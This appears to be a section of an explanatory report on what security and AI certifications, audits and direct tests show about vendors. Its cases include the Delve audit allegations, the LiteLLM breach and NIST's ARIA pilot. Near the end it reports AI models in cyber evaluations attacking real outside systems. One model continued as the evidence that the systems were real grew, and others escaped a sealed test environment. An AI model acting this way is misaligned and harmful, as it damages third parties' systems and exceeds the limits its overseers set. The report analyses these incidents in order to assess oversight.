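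Investors also consider things other than security. ISO/IEC 27001 is expensive to obtain and maintain, while Cyber Essentials is cheaper and a condition of many UK government contracts. Malliouris and Simpson also suggest that investors might take a new certificate as a hint that the company has hidden a breach. They cite earlier research in which share prices rose after security investments that a company could exploit commercially, and fell after investments meant only to improve security. Investors also see little of a company's network, so their reaction is at best an informed guess about what the housing association wants to know.

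### The AI frameworks

None of these studies covers the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Their results are also hard to apply to AI, because they concern hackers, lost data and insurance claims rather than an AI system's mistakes.

A study of ISO/IEC 42001 could avoid one problem in security research, which is that researchers cannot attack every company in the same way and count the break-ins. They could give every vendor's repairs tool the same 3,000 old requests and count the missed emergencies, so the result would not depend on a vendor's willingness to notice its own mistakes. If they tested each tool before and after its vendor became certified, and tested uncertified vendors' tools on the same dates, they could also separate the effect of certification from the general improvement in AI models.

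The AI RMF would be harder to study because it has no certificate, so researchers would first have to find out which vendors had really used it. They would also need the vendors' permission to run the tests, and vendors that expected poor results would be the most likely to refuse.

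## How auditors and audited organisations behave

A buyer can learn something from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate only if auditors find problems and report them. The organisation that wants the certificate chooses the certification body and pays its fee, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to compare auditors' reports with the actual conditions. That is hard for information security, but economists have done it for factory pollution.

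### Factory audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began to require factories with a high potential for pollution to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year and measure the pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left about half under the old rules and randomly chose the rest for a package of four changes:

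- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

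Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. This clustering is suspicious because an auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that passes without standing out. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

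Some auditors probably measured very little. Factories under the old rules paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that properly auditing a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. Some false reporting continued. At the factories under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

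About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the average effect to 0.11, so its size depends partly on a few extreme readings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about auditors' honesty than about the amount of pollution prevented.

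### How similar ISO certification is

| | Gujarat, old rules | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The factory | The organisation seeking the certificate |
| Who approves auditors | The state regulator | A national accreditation body, if the certification body is accredited |
| What the auditor reports | Pollution readings against legal limits | Whether the management system meets the standard |
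| What a bad finding can lead to | A fine, closure or loss of electricity | Time to fix the problem, or no certificate |
| Who needs an audit | Factories covered by the rule | Mostly organisations that choose to have one |

The payment arrangement is the same one that the experiment changed. But a vendor has less to fear from an honest ISO auditor than a factory had from an honest pollution reading. If the auditor finds two former contractors' accounts still open, the vendor can close them and keep its certificate, so it has less reason to look for an auditor who will ignore them. Many vendors also want to know about such problems.

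A lenient ISO auditor, however, is harder to catch. A college could repeat a pollution reading and compare the two numbers. If an ISO auditor accepts a thin risk assessment, a second auditor may disagree but be unable to show that the first was wrong. The 29% therefore can't be used to estimate how many ISO certificates are undeserved. The experiment does show that client-paid audits can fail badly even when dishonest auditors risk losing their approval.

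There is a little evidence on how organisations choose their auditors. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) surveyed German organisations, and 12 or 13 certified ones rated possible reasons for picking their certification body. Twelve gave the top rating to accreditation, eight to the auditors' competence, seven to "fast and easy procedures" and three to low fees. The published averages do not fit the survey's five-point scale, so it is safer to rely on the counts. Organisations that want an easy procedure may just want simple scheduling, or they may want an auditor who asks few questions.

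Eleven of them gave the lowest rating to a customer's request. A customer such as the housing association could use its influence by asking its vendor to use a certification body with experience of AI companies, or at least by asking why the vendor chose its current one.

### Findings about paperwork

An honest auditor can still concentrate on the wrong things. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae studied workplace health and safety audits in *Audit masquerade* (2024). Bateman, writing on the forum of the safety magazine *Safeguard*, summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits were ineffective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and worked more as a source of comfort. Rae also co-wrote the work on probative blindness, the false confidence that uninformative safety checks can create.

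Corrective actions after an audit are a good place to look for this problem. Suppose an auditor discovers the two open accounts. The vendor could close them and check every other system for accounts that should not exist, or it could add a paragraph to the leavers' procedure and raise its version number. Either action would let the vendor mark the finding as closed, but only the first would end the contractors' access.

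Changing a document is sometimes the right response, because the accounts may have stayed open for lack of a rule. Workplace safety also differs from information security, where an auditor can check many controls on a screen. But the housing association could ask for the corrective actions from the vendor's last three audits and count how many changed something other than a document, and it should ask why if none did.

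### What German users report

*Information security management in ICT and non-ICT sector companies* (Mirtsch, Blind and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of certified companies described here. In it, 125 German companies with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate rated their motives, the effects they had noticed and the obstacles they had met on a scale from 1 to 5.

Preventing incidents was the strongest motive overall, at 4.09. Among information and communication technology companies, customer demand was stronger still, at 4.37, compared with 3.29 in other sectors. Responding to a specific incident was the weakest motive, at 1.34. This reduces one concern about comparing breach rates, because few of these companies seem to have sought a certificate after an attack, although some may not have wanted to admit it.

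The companies were positive about the effects, and most confident about the benefits that are hardest to check. They gave 4.35 to greater awareness among employees, 4.24 to better information security and 4.03 to a lower risk of incidents. They gave much lower scores to effects that would appear in their accounts, with 2.56 for lower internal costs from incidents and 1.84 for lower insurance premiums. The perceived benefits may still be real, because a company that had few incidents to begin with would save little.

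The main obstacle was the time required (4.16), followed by the need for outside consultants (3.80). Consultants can bring expertise that a vendor with thirty staff lacks, but they can also supply finished policies that nobody at the vendor has thought about, which is one way decoupling could begin. Lack of commitment from top management was the smallest obstacle (1.70), but companies whose managers lost interest may never have been certified and so would not be in the survey.

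Mirtsch's 2023 study is smaller but has a useful comparison group, organisations that use the standard without a certificate.

| Reported benefit (average score out of 5) | Certified | Uses the standard without a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of security breaches | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Greater awareness among employees | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Better reputation | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Higher sales | 2.8 | 1.8 |

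Only the differences in reputation and sales are statistically significant. With about 15 certified organisations and 25 others, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in security. But the results are consistent with organisations getting the security benefit from doing the work and the commercial benefit from the certificate. If so, a vendor could reasonably pay for a certificate that adds little to its security.

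The survey also asked whether organisations had ever had a security incident. In the published figures, 16 of the 53 users of the standard, certified or not, reported one (30%), compared with 28 of the other 127 participants (22%). Mirtsch nevertheless concludes that users had fewer incidents, and Özmen and colleagues repeat this finding for certified organisations. The figures do not show that the standard prevents incidents. They do not show that it does harm either, because some of the incidents may have happened before the organisation adopted the standard, and users may be better at noticing them.

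More than half of the participants were quality managers, who may have run the system they were rating. Mirtsch acknowledges this bias and the small sample, and notes that the survey measured perceived rather than actual effects.

### Doing more than the standard requires

Stevens, who led the line-by-line reading of three US security standards, later worked with Kokulu and other colleagues to ask practitioners what they do about the gaps. *Above and Beyond* reports detailed survey answers from 40 US security professionals in six sectors. Only ten thought that compliance adequately protected their organisation from most threats, 23 thought it did not, and seven were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organisation had added measures that they believed no standard required of it.

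The most common addition was multi-factor authentication, which 32 participants mentioned. Twenty-six mentioned software that monitors staff computers for suspicious activity, and 21 mentioned regular reviews of who has access to what. ISO/IEC 27001 includes access reviews among its controls, so whether a measure counts as an addition depends on the standard. Stevens and colleagues confirmed that each measure on their list went beyond at least one standard, but they could not check every answer against every standard. They recruited partly through personal contacts, and people interested in the shortcomings of compliance may have been more willing to take part.

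Past incidents were the most common reason for adding measures, and 21 participants brought them up without being asked. After a public data breach, one participant's team was under pressure to show managers that it was "doing something". The new measures were not always related to what had gone wrong. Some participants also said that a security team that prevents every incident finds it harder to defend its budget. A certified vendor with no serious incidents may therefore have excellent security, or it may never have had to look for what its standard leaves out.

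Audits can lead to wasted work. One participant complained about untrained auditors who demanded changes unrelated to the organisation's needs. The study also cites earlier research in which organisations spent a great deal of time preparing for an audit, then tended to neglect its findings until the next one approached. With yearly audits for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, findings could be neglected for many months.

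These answers also hint at how people use voluntary NIST guidance. Thirty-three of the 40 participants used NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, more than any other standard. It calls for authentication "commensurate with the risk", so the researchers could not tell whether multi-factor authentication exceeded the framework or only met it. A survey of AI RMF users would have the same problem, because the meaning of much of its wording also depends on the user's own view of risk.

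### What companies tell the public

In the Finnish study of 97 technology firms, 18 of the 35 certified firms had published their certificate on their website, which usually lets a buyer see its scope without asking. Sixteen firms were very active in publicising their security through press releases, events and special web pages, while 15 did little or nothing. One firm told customers that its certificate made it "a safer partner".

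Twenty-five of the firms reported mandatory training for employees in data protection and security, but firms rarely disclosed incidents or breaches. Customers therefore saw a lot of evidence about the firms' processes but very little about the outcomes. Firms have an obvious motive to stay quiet, because a company that alone published its incidents would look worse than its competitors.

Özmen and colleagues also found six firms that had held a certificate in recent years but showed no sign of renewing it. The researchers counted them as no longer certified. Some may have renewed without announcing it, but a buyer should check a certificate's date as well as its scope.

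*Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation* (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2026) analysed 128 countries between 2006 and 2017. Its results suggest that organisations may use certification as a signal especially where regulation is less strict. If so, buyers may rely on certificates most where a regulator is least likely to discover an undeserved one.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

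New York City requires something closer to evidence of outcomes. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

The summary includes impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7. The ratio measures the AI system's results, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

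In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it. Employers with embarrassing results also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, so the published results may be better than typical ones.

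Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. As in Gujarat, a second check found many more problems. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

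Certification already relies on accreditation as a remedy. Accreditation lets buyers exclude certification bodies that nobody has checked, and the German organisations valued it. But Gujarat's auditors also needed official approval, which required them to meet technical standards and renew every two years. Many filed false reports even though they could lose their approval for doing so. Accreditation is likely to help only if the accreditation body regularly finds bad audits and acts on them.

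An accreditation body can check an auditor by sending an assessor to watch an audit, which is called a witnessed audit. The assessor can see whether the auditor understands encryption or asks sensible questions, but it is harder to learn how the auditor behaves when no assessor is present. In an experiment in Gujarat, the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules during the same period. Good conduct in front of an assessor is therefore weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere, although the experiment did not test witnessed audits directly.

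Auditor rotation did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, the one case where the evidence is clear. The state already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row when the false reports were made. Reporting might have been worse without the limit, but a factory that has to change auditors can still choose another lenient one, and an auditor who wants work from the next factory still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment removes the factory's choice of auditor.

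Random re-checks have the best support, though Duflo and colleagues tested them only as part of the package and could not separate the effects of its parts. They do offer tentative evidence that re-checks helped on their own. When the colleges began visiting factories under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked there became more accurate. The evidence for paying auditors for accuracy is similar. The pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began, but the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonuses, so another change at the start of that year could explain the jump.

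The researchers expected the parts of the package to depend on one another. Higher fees alone might fail because an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. Re-checks alone would leave lenient auditors attractive to clients. The whole package also costs more, since the flat fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying and the re-checks added to that.

An accreditation body could try the same approach with ISO/IEC 27001 by sending a second auditor, unannounced, to a random one in five certified organisations. The second auditor could repeat checks that have a definite answer, such as comparing the list of open accounts with the list of current staff. This would catch an auditor who had skipped the work, but not one who had judged a risk assessment too generously.

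Re-checks would suit the repairs tool itself much better, because a miss rate is a number, like a pollution reading. Ten housing associations that use similar tools could pay into a shared fund that assigns a tester to each vendor at random. They could then repeat one test in five with requests that neither the vendor nor the first tester had seen.

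## Cases in which a certificate and an incident coincided

A case can show that a certified organisation can fail, and how, but not how often certified organisations fail, because only the failures make the news. Nearly 24,000 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2014. If just 1% of them had suffered a serious breach that year, there would have been about 240 stories about breaches at certified companies, almost one for every working day.

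A lack of certificates among breached companies is also weak evidence that certification prevents breaches. PECB, a company that trains people in ISO/IEC 27001 and certifies organisations against it, examined the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015 in a white paper. None of the breached companies held a certificate at the time, and PECB concluded that companies should get one to reduce or eliminate breaches. But hardly any company held one. If 2% of companies of that size were certified and the certificate had no effect, a list of twenty breached companies would still contain no certified ones about two times in three.

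PECB also says that the breached companies either did not use the standard or did not use it properly. On that reasoning, no breach could count against the standard. Some of the companies had implemented its requirements without getting certified, but PECB discounts them because no independent party had checked how well they had done so.

### Delve and the identical audit reports

Delve, a US start-up founded in 2023, sold software that prepares companies for security audits, and it also arranged the auditors. Much of its business was SOC 2, a report in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. US buyers ask for SOC 2 much as European buyers ask for ISO/IEC 27001, and Delve offered both.

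In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports. Three months later, a former client using the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026) published a long analysis of the files in *Delve*. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that the audit firms signed them without checking.

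DeepDelver counted 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were ISO 27001 forms. One oddly worded sentence about scanning devices appears in 493 of the 494 reports. Consultants reuse text and many small software companies have similar security, so this alone proves little. The test results are harder to explain, because all 259 Type 2 reports state that the client had lost no customers and that the auditor could not test the client's response to security incidents because there had been none. The same word is missing from the sentence about incidents in all 259. If each client had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during the audit period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be less than two in a million.

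Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own systems. According to DeepDelver, a spreadsheet row filled with the letter "g" also produced a report, including the page for the independent auditor's opinion.

Inc. reported that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak within days but assured clients that their reports were still valid. The chief executive's email blamed human error and described the files as drafts. DeepDelver writes that Delve also told a client that a draft is only a starting point and that every company in the business works this way. This would be a reasonable defence if the auditors did their own tests and rewrote the conclusions. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that clients had published and found no change except the auditor's signature. The dispute depends on that comparison, which so far comes only from Delve's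 accuser.

In April 2026 the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post from a company that sells privacy compliance services, relays reports that Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave, while one of the founders described the departure as "parting ways". No regulator or court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

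The evidence about ISO/IEC 27001 is weaker than the evidence about SOC 2. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes accusations of fabricated evidence for both. However, the 81 leaked ISO files are registration forms, not audit reports, and DeepDelver's analysis is mostly about SOC 2.

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve client may be more useful to a buyer than the leaked files, partly because it is embarrassing to DeepDelver. Delve's platform offered ready-made policies, minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, and a risk assessment with ten default risks. DeepDelver's company accepted the policies knowing that they were inaccurate. Some of the company's customers never opened the resulting report, but others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had the test done, and it lost several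 deals while it tried to do the work properly.

A buyer can sometimes find out that a certificate means little by asking for the documents behind it. If the repairs-tool vendor sent the housing association a risk assessment that listed ten general IT risks but didn't mention tenants' messages, the association would have good reason to doubt the rest of the documents.

The price could have been a warning too. DeepDelver's company negotiated a SOC 2 audit down from $15,000 to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 audit and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. Software can make audits cheaper without making them worse, but a cheap certificate is a weaker signal. IANS adds that if the certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

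### LiteLLM's three bad hours

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, software that lets developers reach hundreds of AI models through one connection. Developers download its open-source version up to 3.4 million times a day, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers released versions of the software that stole login credentials. The next day, LiteLLM's website still displayed the company's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications, which Delve had arranged.

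Reports differ on how the attackers got in. TechCrunch reported that the malware came through other software that LiteLLM depends on. Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, points to an earlier attack on Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Trend Micro, citing the company that discovered the malware, says the attackers hijacked the maintainers' accounts, skipped the normal release process and published directly to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. These reports are consistent if the attackers got the maintainers' credentials through the compromised scanner.

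According to a timeline from the security company Integrity360, the attackers published the more aggressive of their versions at 10:52 UTC. Researchers at the company FutureSearch found it at 11:48 because a bug in the malware had crashed a computer there. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public warning with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it. PyPI blocked all downloads of LiteLLM at 13:38. If the malware had been better written, the attack might have gone on much longer.

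Would a sound ISO/IEC 27001 audit have prevented this? Several controls in Annex A apply.

| What went wrong | Relevant controls | What an auditor could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised outside tool may have run during development | 5.21 (technology supply chain) | Whether developers approved each new version of an outside tool before using it |
| Attackers took over maintainers' accounts | 5.17 and 8.5 (authentication), 8.2 (privileged access) | Whether publishing needed more than one stolen credential |
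| Attackers bypassed the release process | 8.32 (change management) | Whether it was technically possible to publish without following the process |
| Outsiders noticed first | 8.16 (monitoring) | Whether the maintainers got an alert when a new version appeared |
| Attackers closed the public warning | 5.26 (incident response) | Whether staff could warn users without the hijacked accounts |

An audit probably had its best chance of catching the problem by examining the release process. An auditor who asked an engineer to demonstrate a release, instead of reading the procedure for one, might have noticed that anyone with the right credential could skip every step. But the standard does not require a second person to approve each release, so the company could have recorded the risk and accepted it.

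The scanner is a harder problem because running one is a normal way to meet the control on technical vulnerabilities (8.8), and most auditors would have counted it in LiteLLM's favour. Scope also matters, because if a certificate covered only the company's paid service, the auditor would have had no reason to look at the accounts that publish the free version.

A sound audit would therefore have made the attack less likely to succeed, but a stronger claim is hard to support. Blaming Delve for the attack is even harder to justify, since companies with excellent auditors also lose credentials.

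LiteLLM stopped working with Delve, according to TechCrunch's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announces that the company will recertify for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 with help from Vanta, another seller of compliance software. The company is also looking for independent auditors to verify the result. Keeping the preparation separate from the audit is sensible whether or not the allegations against Delve are true.

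A second Delve client, Context AI, had a security incident that spread to one of its users. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites, had signed up for Context AI's office tool with a work Google account and granted it very broad access, according to Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*. Attackers who compromised Context AI used that access to take over the employee's account and reach some of Vercel's internal systems. Vercel said it had no evidence that the attackers had read the values it marks as sensitive, which it encrypts (The Hacker News, 2026). Vercel was partly at fault. A better certificate might not have helped because, as Forrester's title suggests, Vercel did not treat Context AI as a vendor and so may never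 have asked for one. Delve also had hundreds of clients, so some would have had security incidents however good its work was.

### METR's exposed endpoint

A control can also fail at an organisation whose audit nobody disputes. METR is a research organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) covers the design of the security controls for one of its platforms as of 1 August 2025.

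In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that no sensitive information got out in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

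Neither incident shows that the audit report was wrong. The report covers one platform, and even there, a Type 1 opinion that the controls were suitably designed in August does not rule out someone leaving an endpoint open the following May. A Type 2 report would give more information about daily operation, but only for the period the auditor examined. METR also chose to publish what happened, which the certified firms in the Finnish study rarely did, and a buyer should be careful not to punish METR for disclosing it.

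### Anthropic's models on the real internet

Nobody has questioned the credentials of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company lists ISO 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products. Schellman, an accredited certification body, issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Anthropic's announcement.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models, while being tested on their hacking skills, broke into other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

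The open connection is a security matter, and ISO/IEC 27001 has several controls that apply to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes it to a misunderstanding with the partner, which supplier agreements (5.20) are supposed to prevent. Configuration management (8.9) and the separation of networks (8.22) and environments (8.31) address whether a test environment is closed. Monitoring (8.16) might have caught the problem in minutes. Instead, Anthropic found three of the incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It found the fourth in August, seven months after the incident.

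Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now expects partners to do three things that an auditor could check: verify that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, state in the instructions which systems are off limits, and monitor the tests as they run.

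It is less clear whether an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor would have asked for them beforehand. The tests took place outside Anthropic's own systems, on infrastructure with no access to its customers' data, and may well have been outside the certificate's scope. Even if they were in scope, an honest assessment of information risks might have given the test environment a low score, because it was full of invented companies and contained almost nothing worth stealing. The danger was to other people's systems. Anthropic writes that its internal security was "not a contributing factor", which is fair if that means the protection of its own systems, but information security also includes choosing and checking suppliers.

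The models' conduct is a separate problem. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and regretted relying so heavily on those statements. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the recorded runs and restarted the models partway through. One model, Claude Mythos 5, continued its attack when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes the two faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

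Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. In one version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real situations, since the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

ISO/IEC 27001 does not address those percentages. If the partner had closed the connection properly, no outside organisation would have suffered, but the models would have been just as reckless. ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it includes an impact assessment and controls on verification, but it sets no limit on how often a model may act recklessly. Anthropic tested its models before release and admits that the tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. An auditor would probably have found a large testing programme with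 good records.

OpenAI also has ISO 27001 certification for its products. By Anthropic's account, in the incident that prompted its search, OpenAI's models escaped from a properly sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who had checked the environment's configuration that morning might have found nothing wrong with it.

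### Sorting the failures

| Failure | Examples | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate: nobody did the checks that it implies | Delve's reports, if the allegations are true | A second audit by someone the client did not choose; a request for the risk assessment and test reports |
| True certificate, but a control failed | METR's exposed endpoint; the open connection in Anthropic's tests, if the certificate's scope extended to them | More frequent checks of the control itself |
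| Harm outside the certificate's subject | The recklessness of Anthropic's models | Tests of the model |

LiteLLM is hard to classify. Its maintainers lost control of their accounts, which is a failed control regardless of the audit's quality, but if the allegations against Delve are true, the certificate was also false. The same applies to Context AI, although a Vercel employee's actions also made that breach possible. "A certified company was hacked" could describe any of these situations, which call for different remedies.

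Random re-checks like those Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat could catch false certificates and some failed controls, but not harm outside what the certificate covers, such as a gas leak that the repairs tool ranks as routine.

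## What direct tests of AI systems add, and where they fall short

Only a test can show how often the repairs tool ranks a gas leak as routine. Testers can try the tool on stored requests, attack it, watch people use it, or keep measuring its performance after release. These methods can supply results for different subcategories of the AI RMF.

| Method | Example for the repairs tool | Subcategories it could fill |
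|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test, on a fixed set of cases with known answers | Share of 1,500 old emergencies ranked as routine, in total and by the tenant's language | Measure 2.3 and 2.5 (performance), 2.11 (fairness) |
| Adversarial testing, or red teaming | How many tricks moved a dripping tap to the top of the queue, out of those tried | Measure 2.7 (security), 2.10 (privacy), part of 2.6 (safety) |
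| Field trial with users | Whether housing staff notice and overrule a wrong ranking | Measure 2.3 and 2.5, 4.2 (performance in the setting of use) |
| Monitoring after release | Emergencies missed each month, judged by what the engineers found when they visited | Measure 2.4 (behaviour in use), 4.3 (improvement or decline), Manage 4.1 |

Benchmarks are the easiest tests to repeat, but a model's training data may have included the questions, which testers call contamination. Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark result if their measure of contamination reaches 0.40. They also note that a model can get different scores on the same questions, depending on whether testers compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer or read the text it writes. A buyer should therefore ask how testers produced a score.

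Monitoring covers real use, but it counts only the mistakes that someone notices. If the tool ranks a report of a gas leak as routine and the tenant gives up and rings the gas company, the vendor's figures may not include the mistake. The association could catch some of these cases by having someone read fifty randomly chosen "routine" messages every week.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has piloted a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to describe TV series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or give travel advice. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold.

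NIST tested AI applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script with questions such as how to make hamburgers for someone with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes and then filled in a questionnaire. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

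Seven annotators also judged 508 of the conversations. NIST (2025) converted the judgements and questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published example results for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: TV without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

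The applications had different tasks, so their scores cannot show which one is best. The scores also come without any measure of uncertainty. But performance did differ between levels of testing. Application A did very well on the script and worse once people used it, while application C did badly on the script and much better with its users.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for application C. Users may have missed mistakes that the annotators spotted, the model may perform poorly on single scripted questions, or the script may not have resembled real use. The first would be the most worrying, because someone with coeliac disease could be happy with a recipe that contains flour and not report a problem until it made them ill. However, the script for meal planning had only eight questions, so a few bad answers could have produced the high score.

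Field testers gave Application B the best possible score for avoiding spoilers but middling scores for being helpful, complete and satisfying. The annotators still found that it had broken its rules in some of the same conversations. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so the application may have avoided spoilers partly by giving little information.

A document review could not have found any of this. The reviewer would have seen a rule against spoilers, a test plan and perhaps a signed release decision, but none of these would show that viewers found the application unhelpful. Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that red teaming and field testing can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance.

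The pilot also showed how much a test can depend on judgement. In the uncalibrated annotations, annotators judged 185 times that an application had broken its rules and 445 times that it had not, and could not tell 111 times. In a smaller, calibrated set, they found violations in 49 of 267 cases, or 18%. The red teamers were trying to cause violations, so the 18% is not an error rate for ordinary use.

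ARIA's scoring system is meant to cover all seven of the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, plus three other dimensions, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*. The pilot scored only validity and reliability.

NIST has since concentrated on helping organisations run their own tests. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes a separate NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, which sets out a four-stage method for designing tests around an AI system's own risks. NIST (2026) took comments on the draft until 6 October and particularly sought them from people who use evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. A vendor that follows the method will probably choose better tests, but it will still choose them itself.

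### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that takes some of that choice away. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) runs models on data that their developers have never seen, so a developer cannot train on the answers. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far, all of which involve interpreting images:

- 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons
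- 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome
- 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events

NIST publishes the results of every model submitted and names the organisation that submitted it, so a vendor that takes part cannot hide a bad result. Participation is voluntary, however, so a vendor can avoid a bad result by not taking part. According to the road map, NIST (2026) will include measures of uncertainty, which the ARIA pilot lacked.

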